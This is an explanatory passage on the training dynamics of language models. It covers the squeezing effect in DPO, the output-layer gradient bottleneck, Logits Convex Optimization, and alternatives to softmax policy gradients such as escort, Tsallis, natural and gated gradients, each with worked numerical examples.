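Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, separate what a network shares with the table from what it adds. Suppose the model trains on one token at prefix $u$, and we observe the next-token distribution $p_o$ at prefix $o$. To first order in the learning rate, its log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log p_o\approx-\eta\,\big(I-\mathbf 1p_o^\top\big)\,K(o,u)\,G_u .$$

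The residual $G_u$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at $u$. For supervised fine-tuning on token $v$, it is $p_u-e_v$. The kernel $K(o,u)$ is the Jacobian of the logits at $o$ multiplied by the transposed Jacobian at $u$, and it determines how the residual at $u$ changes the logits at $o$. The matrix on the left subtracts the average logit change under $p_o$, so the probabilities still sum to one.

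This is the score inner-product rule written for single prefixes, and Tomihari uses the same kernel for reinforcement learning. In a token-level table, $K(o,u)$ is the identity matrix if $o$ and $u$ are the same prefix and zero otherwise. The softmax term and the residual have the same form in a network as in the table, so weight sharing enters only through the kernel. To extend the formula over many steps, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative strength of these influences stays fairly stable during training.

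They tested the formula on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 preferred answers from one of two preference datasets. During training they tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of text for 500 of the prompts.

The preferred answers became steadily more probable. Rephrased versions, which were not in the training data, first became more probable, then less probable. Random sequences of words only became less probable. Ren and Sutherland explain this by two opposing effects. The kernel spreads part of the increase to similar texts, while softmax lowers the probability of everything else. The spread increase fades as the model learns the targets and the residual shrinks.

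The preferred answer to one training question also became more probable as a response to a different question. The table could not produce this effect, because the two questions have separate rows. Ren and Sutherland suggest the effect is one reason fine-tuned models sometimes answer a question with facts or phrases that belong to another.

### Squeezing: where the probability goes

Other effects occur even without shared weights. When training pushes down token d in the four-token example, one step along $p-e_d$, the negative of its score function, with a learning rate of 1 lowers the logit of d by 0.99 and raises those of a, b and c by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09. The most likely token therefore gets the largest logit increase. The table compares the probabilities after this step with those after a step that pushes down b instead.

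| Token | Before | After pushing down d | After pushing down b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.809 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.110 |
| c | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| d | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

In the first case, d loses less than 0.008, yet a gains 0.083. More than 90 per cent of this gain comes from b and c, which training did not penalise. In the second case, about 91 per cent of a's gain comes from b, the penalised token. Pushing down an improbable token therefore mostly moves probability from the other alternatives to the most probable token. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

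To first order, a token $v$ other than d gains probability only if

$$p_v>\sum_u p_u^2-p_d .$$

The right-hand side is 0.448 here, so only token a gains probability. For four equally likely tokens it is zero, so all three other tokens gain. Squeezing is therefore strongest when the distribution is concentrated on a few tokens and the penalised token is rare. It also lowers entropy, from 0.93 to 0.79 in the first case, as the covariance formula predicts for a token with low probability and low advantage.

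The strength of the effect depends on the objective. If d has a reward of −1 and the other tokens have 0, the exact policy gradient scales this push by the probability of d, which is one hundredth here. A loss that directly lowers the log-probability of d applies the full push however rare d is.

### A test on preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is such a loss. It trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or sampling during training. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises

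$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The gradient pushes $y^+$ up and $y^-$ down with equal weights, $\lambda$ times one minus the value of $\sigma$. Neither weight contains the probability of the answer. In the common off-policy version, people or other models wrote the answers beforehand, so the trained model may consider both improbable.

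Researchers had already noticed that DPO often makes even the preferred answers less probable, and Ren and Sutherland found the same in their models. The probability of the rejected answers fell faster than that of the preferred ones, so the models learned to distinguish them, but every other kind of answer Ren and Sutherland tracked also became less probable.

To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model the preferred answer token by token and recorded the log-probability of its most likely next token at each step. The sum over the answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, so the most likely tokens had gained probability, as the free-logit calculation predicts. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers from −130 to −90.

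The kernel also accounts for finer differences. The probabilities of rephrased rejected answers fell faster than those of rephrased preferred answers, although the models had trained on neither. With a tabular policy, this difference would appear only where the texts share prefixes.

If squeezing harms DPO because the rejected answers are improbable, making them more probable beforehand should help. To test this, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned one model on both preferred and rejected answers and another on only the preferred ones, then trained both with DPO. ChatGPT and Claude 3 compared the two models' answers. The table shows how often each judge chose the model fine-tuned on both kinds of answer.

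| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model with extra fine-tuning did slightly worse at first but better after DPO. The other answers also lost probability more slowly, which supports the explanation. But that model had also been trained on more text, and the two judges disagreed about how much it had improved.

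Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for a single softmax and leave a full analysis of sequences to future work. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also describes squeezing in models that process images and text, and attributes it to rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability.

Reinforcement learning samples outputs from the current policy, so very improbable outputs are rare in training, but individual tokens can still be improbable. If every next-token distribution in a 1,000-token answer resembled the example, about ten of the sampled tokens would have a probability of 0.01. When the answer is wrong, algorithms such as GRPO assign all its tokens the same negative advantage and push these ten down at nearly full strength. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO and proposes a score for identifying harmful tokens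 before each update.

### What the output layer lets through

The last layer of a language model computes the logits as $z=Wh$, where the hidden state $h$ is a vector with $D$ entries and the matrix $W$ has one row for each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary. $D$ is usually much smaller than $K$. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, $D$ is 4,096 and $K$ is about 128,000.

If the output layer shares no weights with the input layer, the kernel of Ren and Sutherland splits into

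$$K(o,u)=\langle h_o,h_u\rangle\,I+W\,J_o\,J_u^\top W^\top,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the weights of the lower layers. Training $W$ itself produces the first term. This term can change the logits at a prefix in any direction, as in a table, but it also makes the same change at every other prefix in proportion to the similarity of the hidden states. The second term comes from training the lower layers, which can only change the logits in directions that the $D$ columns of $W$ can produce. With frozen features, only the first term remains.

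Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, stack the logits for all prefixes in the training data into one matrix, with one row per prefix. To first order, a single update of the network changes this matrix by a matrix of rank at most $2D$. If the logits were free parameters, their gradient would have rank close to the vocabulary size under mild conditions on the data, so no update of the network can follow it exactly.

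In 2018, researchers described a softmax bottleneck, in which a model with a small $D$ cannot represent every set of next-token distributions. Godey and Artzi argue that the restriction on learning matters separately from this limit on representation. They prove that a model with $D=2$ can give the most likely next token its correct probability to any accuracy, although training may fail to find the necessary weights.

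A two-dimensional hidden state is small enough for a hand calculation. Let the rows of $W$ for a, b, c and d be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and let fixed offsets on the logits give the same four probabilities as before. The direction that raises d in logit space, and the part of it that a change in the hidden state can reproduce, are

$$(-0.60,\,-0.30,\,-0.09,\,0.99)\quad\text{and}\quad(-0.255,\,-0.645,\,0.255,\,0.645).$$

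The full vector has length 1.20, and the reproducible part has length 0.98. The remainder has length 0.69 and never reaches the lower layers.

The restriction can also change which tokens gain probability. If training lowers the probability of d by moving only the hidden state, with a learning rate of 1, the probability of a falls from 0.60 to 0.47 and that of b rises from 0.30 to 0.51. Token b gains because its row in $W$ points in the opposite direction to d's. The guarantee that the most likely token gains therefore need not hold when training changes the lower layers. In the DPO experiments, the most likely tokens still gained.

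### Is 95 to 99 per cent of the training signal lost?

Godey and Artzi report that the output layer suppresses 95 to 99 per cent of the gradient norm. They computed the gradient of the ordinary next-token loss on 10,000 web documents, using pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. They then divided the norm of the part that $W^\top$ maps to zero by the norm of the whole gradient.

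This is a ratio of lengths. The squares of the lost and surviving lengths add up to the whole, but the lengths themselves do not. In the example, the layer loses 58 per cent of the length and transmits 82 per cent, which is 33 and 67 per cent of the squared length. A loss of 95 per cent of the length therefore leaves 31 per cent, or 10 per cent of the squared length, and a loss of 99 per cent leaves 14 per cent, or 2 per cent of the squared length. This agrees with the cosine similarity of about 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi measured between the gradient before and after projection.

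One would expect a loss of this size if the layer's directions were unrelated to the gradient. A random set of 4,096 directions among 128,000 would keep about 3 per cent of the gradient's squared length, and the discarded part would be about 98 per cent as long as the full gradient. A better choice of directions could keep more, since Godey and Artzi found that a relatively small number of dimensions contains 50 to 70 per cent of the signal.

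Calling the missing part a lost training signal is also misleading. The output matrix $W$ receives the whole logit gradient, so only the layers below it miss any of it. Those layers still receive the correct gradient for their own weights, because to first order no change in the hidden state could have moved the logits in the missing directions. The gradient is incomplete only by comparison with a policy that has a free logit for every token at every prefix.

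Godey and Artzi tested whether this slows learning by pretraining eight models with about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same internal layers with a width of 4,096, but the output layer passed through an intermediate step of 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The widest version reached the narrowest version's final loss after 700 million tokens, about 16 times sooner. But the narrowest could also represent fewer distributions, so this result doesn't separate slower learning from limited expressiveness. Doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096, which is closer to a choice that developers face, raised the average benchmark score by only 0.55 points.

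To isolate the effect on learning, they used an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A model with a hidden size of 576 can represent this language for any vocabulary size, but training became harder as the vocabulary grew, and it failed at every learning rate they tried with the largest vocabulary, which had 131,072 symbols. The total amount of text stayed the same, so a model saw each symbol about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and about 300 times with the largest. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from having fewer examples of each symbol.

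These experiments all concern pretraining or use pretraining data, not reinforcement learning. The geometry partly carries over, because the policy gradient for a sampled token is the same vector $e_v-p$ multiplied by the advantage, so at a given prefix the same fraction of it passes back through the output layer. But RLHF starts with trained weights and learns from one reward per output, which may limit its speed more than the output layer does. The pretraining results therefore do not show whether a wider output layer would speed up RLHF, or by how much.

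### Training towards target logits

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* proposes a different loss for a similar goal. PPO's objective is non-concave in the logits, and its gradient can grow while training is making progress. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and an advantage of −1. The gradient with respect to its logit has size $\rho(1-p)$, where $\rho$ is PPO's probability ratio and $p$ is the token's current probability. This size rises from 0.1 to 0.224 as the probability falls to 0.72, just before clipping stops the update at a ratio of 0.8.

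The proposed method, Logits Convex Optimization (LCO), first computes where the logits should end up. If a KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ holds the policy near the one that generated the samples, the best logits at a prefix are

$$z^\star_v=z^{\mathrm{old}}_v+\frac{A_v}{\lambda}.$$

This is the optimum $p^\star$ applied to a single prefix, with advantages in place of rewards. Training then fits the network to this target by minimising a loss that is convex in the logits. One version minimises the squared distance to $z^\star$. Another uses log-cosh, which penalises large errors less heavily. A third, LCO-KLD, minimises the KL divergence from the target distribution to the policy. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the policy's probabilities minus the target's, so it shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the target.

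The target also avoids squeezing. If d is sampled with an advantage of −1 and the method sets the other tokens' unknown advantages to zero, the target probabilities for $\lambda=1$ are 0.604, 0.302, 0.091 and 0.004. Tokens a, b and c gain the probability that d loses, divided in proportion to their old probabilities. With a tabular policy, the squared loss changes only the logit of d. The first step of LCO-KLD points in the same direction as the policy gradient but is much smaller, and later steps lead to the target. A network usually cannot reach the target exactly, because its output layer restricts which combinations of logits it can produce.

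In the main experiments, LCO received advantages for every token in the vocabulary from a larger model trained with DPO, while PPO and GRPO learn only from the tokens they sample. Part of LCO's lead could therefore come from this extra information. In further runs, LCO received advantages only for sampled tokens. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved on the first attempt.

| Policy | Source of the advantages | LCO learns from | Baseline | LCO-KLD |
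|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | DPO-trained model | all tokens | 57.8 (GRPO) | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | DPO-trained model | all tokens | 67.8 (PPO) | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DPO-trained model | sampled tokens | 55.2 (PPO) | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | answer checker | sampled tokens | 56.2 (GRPO) | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | answer checker | sampled tokens | 44.7 (GRPO) | 46.2 |

The advantage persisted for Qwen3-1.7B without the extra information. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with an answer checker, it was smaller than the variation between runs. Instruction-following results were also uneven. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which was judged by a GPT-4o model and corrected for answer length, Qwen3-4B had a win rate of 32.9 per cent with LCO-KLD and 27.2 per cent with PPO. With a three-billion-parameter Mistral model, GRPO did slightly better than all versions of LCO.

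The two methods differed most clearly in stability. After about 6,000 steps, PPO's gradients began to fluctuate, the probabilities of its sampled tokens fell sharply and its accuracy declined, while LCO-KLD continued to improve. PPO's entropy rose in this phase, whereas Cui and colleagues observed entropy collapse. Their covariance formula allows entropy to move in either direction. In the four-token example, rewarding token a lowers entropy by 0.083 per unit of learning rate, and penalising it raises entropy by the same amount.

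## Replacing the softmax or the plain gradient

Several of the stalls above occur because the gradient for a table of logits multiplies each output's advantage by its probability, so a good but rare output gains probability slowly. One can either replace softmax with another map from parameters to probabilities or keep softmax and change the direction of the update.

In the slow run with three outputs, the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and the starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so the expected reward is 0.149 and the advantages are 0.851, 0.751 and −0.049. The table compares how fast each log-probability initially changes per unit of learning rate.

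| Method | Best | Second-best | Worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, plain gradient | 0.050 | 0.079 | −0.005 | −0.029 |
| Direct parameterisation | 33.3 | 4.7 | −0.6 | +28.7 |
| Escort with $p=2$, Hadamard | 3.40 | 3.00 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| Tsallis f-softargmax, starting at its reference policy | 0.050 | 0.079 | −0.005 | −0.029 |
| Softmax, natural gradient | 0.851 | 0.751 | −0.049 | +0.100 |
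| Softmax, delightful gradient | 0.045 | 0.070 | −0.004 | −0.025 |

The same learning rate has a different effect under each parameterisation, so only the sign of the last column can be compared between rows. A positive value means that the best output gains on the second-best from the first step.

### Probabilities as parameters

Under the direct parameterisation, the derivative of expected reward with respect to an output's probability is its reward, so the gradient is (1, 0.9, 0.1) for every policy. A step in this direction makes the probabilities sum to more than one, so the algorithm projects the result onto the nearest valid distribution. For a small step, the projection subtracts the average reward from each component of the gradient, leaving (0.333, 0.233, −0.567).

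The probability of the best output minus that of the second-best starts at −0.04, and each step increases it by 0.1 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.4 it reaches 1 after 26 steps, while softmax needed more than 7,000 steps just to move away from the second-best output. Since expected reward is linear in the probabilities, a single step with a learning rate of 10.4 would also reach the optimum.

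For problems with several states, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the best policy found in $T$ steps is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum once

$$T>\frac{64\,\gamma\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\,D^2 .$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $D$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often training starts there. The theorem assumes exact gradients. *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient under Hadamard Parameterization* (Liu, Chen and Wei, 2023) reports that later analyses improved the rate to $1/t$ and showed that training reaches the optimum in finitely many steps.

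The direct parameterisation removes the action's probability from the gradient but not the probability of reaching the state, so the gradient can still vanish. Agarwal and colleagues show this with a chain example. If the right action has a probability below 1/4 in each of $H+2$ states, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ for long enough chains, which is below $10^{-71}$ for $H=600$.

### Powers instead of exponentials

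Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, propose the escort transform,

$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{|\theta_y|^p}{\sum_z|\theta_z|^p},\qquad p\ge1,$$

as a remedy for two faults of softmax. The first, the "gravity well", is the attraction to suboptimal outputs seen in the slow run. They prove that, for some starting policies, leaving such an output takes at least a constant divided by $\Delta\,\pi_0(y^\star)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. The second, "damping", affects supervised learning. With a single correct label, the cross-entropy loss under softmax eventually falls only like $1/t$, because the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves.

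The derivative of expected reward with respect to an escort parameter contains $\pi(y)^{1-1/p}$ instead of $\pi(y)$. To see the effect on the policy, use gradient flow with a learning rate of $\|\theta\|_p^2/p^2$. A short calculation then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y)=\pi(y)^{1-2/p}A(y)-\sum_z\pi(z)^{2-2/p}A(z).$$

The last term is the same for all outputs. For very large $p$, the formula approaches the softmax formula. At $p=2$, the power of $\pi(y)$ disappears and the last term is zero, so each output's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its advantage. In the example, the best output gains on the second-best from the start only if $p$ is below about 2.2.

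With exact gradients and a learning rate that grows with the length of the parameter vector, Mei and colleagues prove that for $p=1$ and $p\ge2$ the missing reward is at most

$$\frac{9N^{1/p}}{c^{\,2-2/p}\,t},$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs and $c$ is again the lowest probability that the best output ever reaches. In the three-output example with $p=2$, that probability never falls below its starting value, so the bound is about $1{,}600/t$. The softmax bound is worse than $50{,}000/t$. But from a uniform start, the escort bound still grows like $N^{2-1/p}$, which is hopeless for whole texts at any $p$.

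For supervised learning, $p=2$ restores exponential convergence. If the correct label starts with a probability of 0.01, the loss is guaranteed to shrink by a factor of at least $e$ every 206 steps.

The Hadamard parameterisation sets each probability to the square of a parameter and keeps the parameter vector at length one. For one prompt, a step multiplies each parameter by $1+2\eta A(y)$ and then rescales the vector. Liu and colleagues show that this update produces the same policies as the escort transform with $p=2$ and a learning rate proportional to $\|\theta\|^2$. They prove a $1/t$ rate with no explicit dependence on the number of states or actions, followed by exponential convergence after some finite time. The result requires exact gradients and does not specify how long the first phase lasts.

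Both parameterisations take little compute, but they cause problems near zero. If a parameter is exactly zero, its output has probability zero and, for $p>1$, a zero gradient, so the parameter stays at zero. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) also points out that the escort parameters cannot all be zero at once, whereas softmax returns a uniform distribution when they are.

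Mei and colleagues tested the escort transform on problems with up to 100 actions and in a grid world with one goal worth 1.0 and four lesser goals worth 0.7. In the grid world, a small network with softmax stalled because of the lesser goals, while one using the escort transform with $p=2$ quickly learned to reach the best goal. On handwritten digits with sampled batches, the escort transform with $p=4$ avoided the plateaus seen with softmax.

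### Matching the regulariser to the parameterisation

Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, define a whole family of alternatives. Their f-softargmax policy is the distribution $\nu$ that maximises

$$\sum_y\nu(y)\,\theta_y-D_f(\nu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $D_f$ is a measure of distance between distributions. If $D_f$ is the KL divergence, this gives softmax with $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ added to the logits. The Tsallis divergence with $0<\alpha<1$ gives a power law,

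$$\pi_\theta(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\big(1-(1-\alpha)(\theta_y-\mu)\big)^{-1/(1-\alpha)},$$

where the number $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to one. There is no formula for $\mu$, so a program has to find it numerically for every distribution.

Labbi and colleagues then penalise the distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with the same $D_f$ and a coefficient $\lambda$. For a single prompt, the optimal parameters are $r(y)/\lambda$ up to a constant, as they are for softmax with a KL penalty.

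If training starts at the reference policy, the first Tsallis update is the same as the softmax update. From a different starting policy, it can be smaller. With $\alpha=0.5$, a uniform reference and no penalty, the derivative for the best output in the example is 0.0015, compared with 0.0085 for softmax.

The benefit appears when the parameters are far apart. With two outputs and a uniform reference, a gap of 20 between the parameters gives the less likely output a probability of $2\times10^{-9}$ under softmax, but 0.004 under Tsallis with $\alpha=0.5$. A Tsallis policy therefore needs much more extreme parameters before its gradient becomes as small as the softmax gradient.

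Labbi and colleagues prove convergence for tabular policies with sampled gradients, which the escort and Hadamard results do not cover. Their bound on the number of samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best unregularised reward is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ with the Tsallis pairing and exponential with softmax and entropy. Both are upper bounds, and the Tsallis bound is lower only when $\varepsilon$ is small. Ignoring constants, for a single decision with a smallest reference probability of 0.01 and $\alpha=0.5$, the bounds at $\varepsilon=0.1$ are about $10^{34}$ samples for softmax and $10^{46}$ for Tsallis. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, they are about $10^{218}$ for softmax and $10^{62}$ for Tsallis.

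In their experiments, they replaced softmax and the entropy bonus in PPO with the Tsallis versions. Values of $\alpha$ below 1 helped in a pole-balancing task, especially when they added noise to the rewards. In grids where only one sequence of moves leads to the reward, $\alpha=0.7$ did best on the largest sizes. They tuned the learning rate and temperature separately for each $\alpha$, and no single value of $\alpha$ was best on both tasks.

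### Natural gradient: the same policy change from any logits

The natural gradient keeps the parameterisation but corrects for it. It multiplies the gradient by the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix,

$$F=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[s(y)\,s(y)^\top\big],$$

where $s(y)$ is the score function. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the resulting direction $w$ solves a regression problem: it minimises

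$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(A(y)-w\cdot s(y))^2\big].$$

The rest follows in two steps. Suppose that the parameters can move the policy in every possible direction, as in the tabular policy and the token-level table. The score functions can then fit any function of the outputs whose average is zero. The advantage is such a function, so the fit is exact and $w\cdot s(y)=A(y)$ for every output. By the chain rule, $w\cdot s(y)$ is also the speed at which the log-probability of $y$ changes. Therefore

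$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y)=A(y),\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=\sum_y\pi(y)A(y)\,r(y)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[A(y)^2].$$

Each output's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its advantage, whichever full set of logits one uses, and the expected reward grows at a rate equal to the reward variance. In the earlier example with the outputs aa, ab, ba and bb, the log-probabilities in both tables now change at a rate of 3/4 for aa and −1/4 for the others. The two tables agree exactly only for infinitely small steps. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the probability of aa from 0.25 to 0.475 in the tabular policy and to 0.455 in the token-level table.

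The formula also explains an observation by Mei and colleagues, who found that the escort transform with $p=2$ performed much like mirror descent with a KL penalty. For a tabular policy, a natural gradient step adds $\eta A(y)$ to each logit and gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,r(y)}.$$

This is one exact round of the mirror descent that Huang and colleagues approximate with reference resets, with $\lambda=1/\eta$. Escort with $p=2$ follows the same path under gradient flow, but Mei and colleagues prove that the escort update itself is not mirror descent with any regulariser.

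In the three-output example, a learning rate of 0.4 increases the logarithm of the ratio of the best output's probability to the second-best's by 0.04 per step. The two outputs are equally probable after 41 steps, and the best one reaches a probability of 99 per cent after 156. Low reward variance still slows the growth of expected reward, but the policy no longer gets stuck. If only the two good outputs remained and the best had a probability of 0.002, the expected reward would barely rise at first, but the two would become equally probable after only about 155 steps, compared with 6,400 with the plain gradient.

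For exact gradients and a uniform start, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the missing reward after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac1{(1-\gamma)^2T}.$$

This holds for any learning rate and does not depend on the number of states. For a single decision among $32{,}000^{10}$ outputs, a learning rate of 1 guarantees a gap below 0.01 after about 10,500 steps, whereas the plain-gradient bound gives no useful guarantee until around $10^{90}$ steps.

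With fewer parameters, the regression usually leaves an error, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. The linear softmax policy with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) has no such error, because two parameters are enough to move three probabilities in every possible direction. The natural gradient recovers the best output from $\theta=(-1,3)$, where plain gradient flow never does.

### Filtering the gradient by advantage and surprise

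Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, avoid the matrix by weighting each output's contribution to the ordinary gradient. The weight, or gate, is

$$g(y)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{-A(y)\log\pi(y)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ a temperature. They call the product of advantage and surprisal, $-A(y)\log\pi(y)$, "delight". A rare good output receives a weight near 1 and a rare bad one a weight near 0. In the limit of zero temperature, the gate simply drops every output with a negative advantage.

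The gate targets the bad outputs, which keep the second-best output's advantage positive by holding the average reward down. The gate hardly changes the first update of the example, because there the policy mostly gives the worst output. Its effect appears later, for instance at probabilities of 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05:

| Update | Speed of the best output's logit | Speed of the second-best output's logit |
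|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0014 | 0.0367 |
| Gate with temperature 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0036 |
| Gate with temperature 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

The best output gains probability here only at zero temperature, and then only slightly. Mei and Osband nevertheless report that a policy starting with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 escapes much faster at temperature 1 than with the plain gradient.

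Their main theorem concerns the zero-temperature gate under gradient flow. Suppose the policy gives output $j$ with probability $1-\varepsilon_0$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is small, and the best of $K$ outputs has a probability of at least $\varepsilon_0/K$. The policy then either leaves this region or makes the best output as probable as $j$ within a time of

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\log\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(y^\star)},$$

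where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the best output and $j$. Mei and Osband describe this as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio. But the theorem's condition implies $\varepsilon_0\le K\pi_0(y^\star)$, so the bound is at least proportional to $1/\pi_0(y^\star)$. The gate removes the push from bad outputs, whereas the best output's own probability still limits how fast its logit can rise. The natural gradient removes that limit too.

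The paper also says that the set of policies near $j$ where the best output loses ground has measure zero, but in the example this set has positive area. At probabilities of 0.005, 0.945 and 0.05, the second-best output's logit rises at 0.0014 and the best output's at 0.0005, even with the zero-temperature gate. The global convergence theorems have a different gap, because their proofs use an update that multiplies each probability by $\exp(\eta\max\{A(y),0\})$ and renormalises. This update is closer to a natural gradient step than to the gated gradient that the paper proposes.

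The gate can be harmful when situations share parameters. Mei and Osband construct two equally likely situations in which one parameter sets the probability $q$ of an action that earns 10 in the first and −100 in the second. Not acting earns 0. The plain gradient correctly drives $q$ to zero. The zero-temperature gate discards the large negative signal, so $q$ settles at $1/11$, with an average reward of about −4. At temperature 1, $q$ can settle near 0.116. A similar conflict arises in a language model if a phrase is useful for one prompt and harmful for another.

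In one of two tests, Mei and Osband reduced the gap between the two best rewards in a three-output problem from 0.5 to 0.01. The escape time grew roughly in proportion to the inverse of the gap with the gate, and faster than that with the plain gradient. The starting logits of −1, 5 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.002, 0.98 and 0.018, although the paper reports 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05. Neither set of probabilities meets the theorem's condition.

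The second test starts with a small network trained to give the same wrong digit for every image, then switches to rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. After 10,000 steps, the error with the gate was about the same however long the wrong training had lasted, while the error with the plain gradient was higher after longer wrong training. This is evidence that the gate can help a network with shared weights. However, all wrong digits earn the same reward, so no output is worse than the one the policy starts with, and the test does not involve the trap the theorem describes.

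### Why language models keep softmax

*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) observes that the vast majority of practitioners combine the policy gradient with softmax. There are good practical reasons to do so for language models.

The Fisher matrix has one row and one column for each parameter, so for a model with eight billion parameters it has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, which take up about 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. One can solve the regression without storing the matrix, but a batch of 8,192 outputs determines at most 8,192 directions out of eight billion. The solution could match the advantages of all the sampled outputs and still change the probabilities of other outputs unpredictably. Agarwal and colleagues mention that TRPO, which limits the KL divergence of each update, is closely related to the natural gradient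 when steps are small.

Sampling creates a second difficulty. The exact softmax gradient is slow for unlikely outputs because it weights each output by its probability. An algorithm that samples outputs applies this weight by drawing each output with that probability, so each draw contributes the advantage times a score function of moderate length. A method that removes the weight from the exact gradient must divide by the probability in the sampled one, which makes the estimate large when an unlikely output is drawn. In the three-output example, an unbiased estimate of the best output's natural-gradient step is 85 in one draw out of 100 and zero in the rest.

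Adam already provides part of the correction in a table. Its first step moves every logit by the same amount in the direction of that logit's gradient, so the best and second-best outputs rise equally fast in the example. This fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that vanishing gradients were worse with plain gradient steps than with Adam. But in a network, Adam rescales the update to each weight, and each weight affects many outputs, so Adam cannot correct for the probability of each output separately.

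Pretrained weights are another obstacle. A network trained with softmax often produces negative logits, and the escort transform ignores their sign, so a token with a logit of −10 would become as probable as one with a logit of 10. Converting each logit $z$ to an escort parameter $e^{z/p}$ preserves the probabilities, but the network still computes $z$, so the gradient with respect to its weights does not change. To benefit, developers would have to retrain the network to output the escort parameters directly. The f-softargmax family fits pretrained models better because setting all its parameters to zero reproduces the reference policy, but the original model would then have to supply its probabilities for every generated token.

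The experiments on the escort transform, the Tsallis policies and the delightful gradient did not use language models. The closest evidence from language models comes from Logits Convex Optimization. Its target logits are exactly those given by a natural gradient step on a token-level table with a learning rate of $1/\lambda$. Because the method also changes the loss, its results do not show how much the natural-gradient target itself helps.
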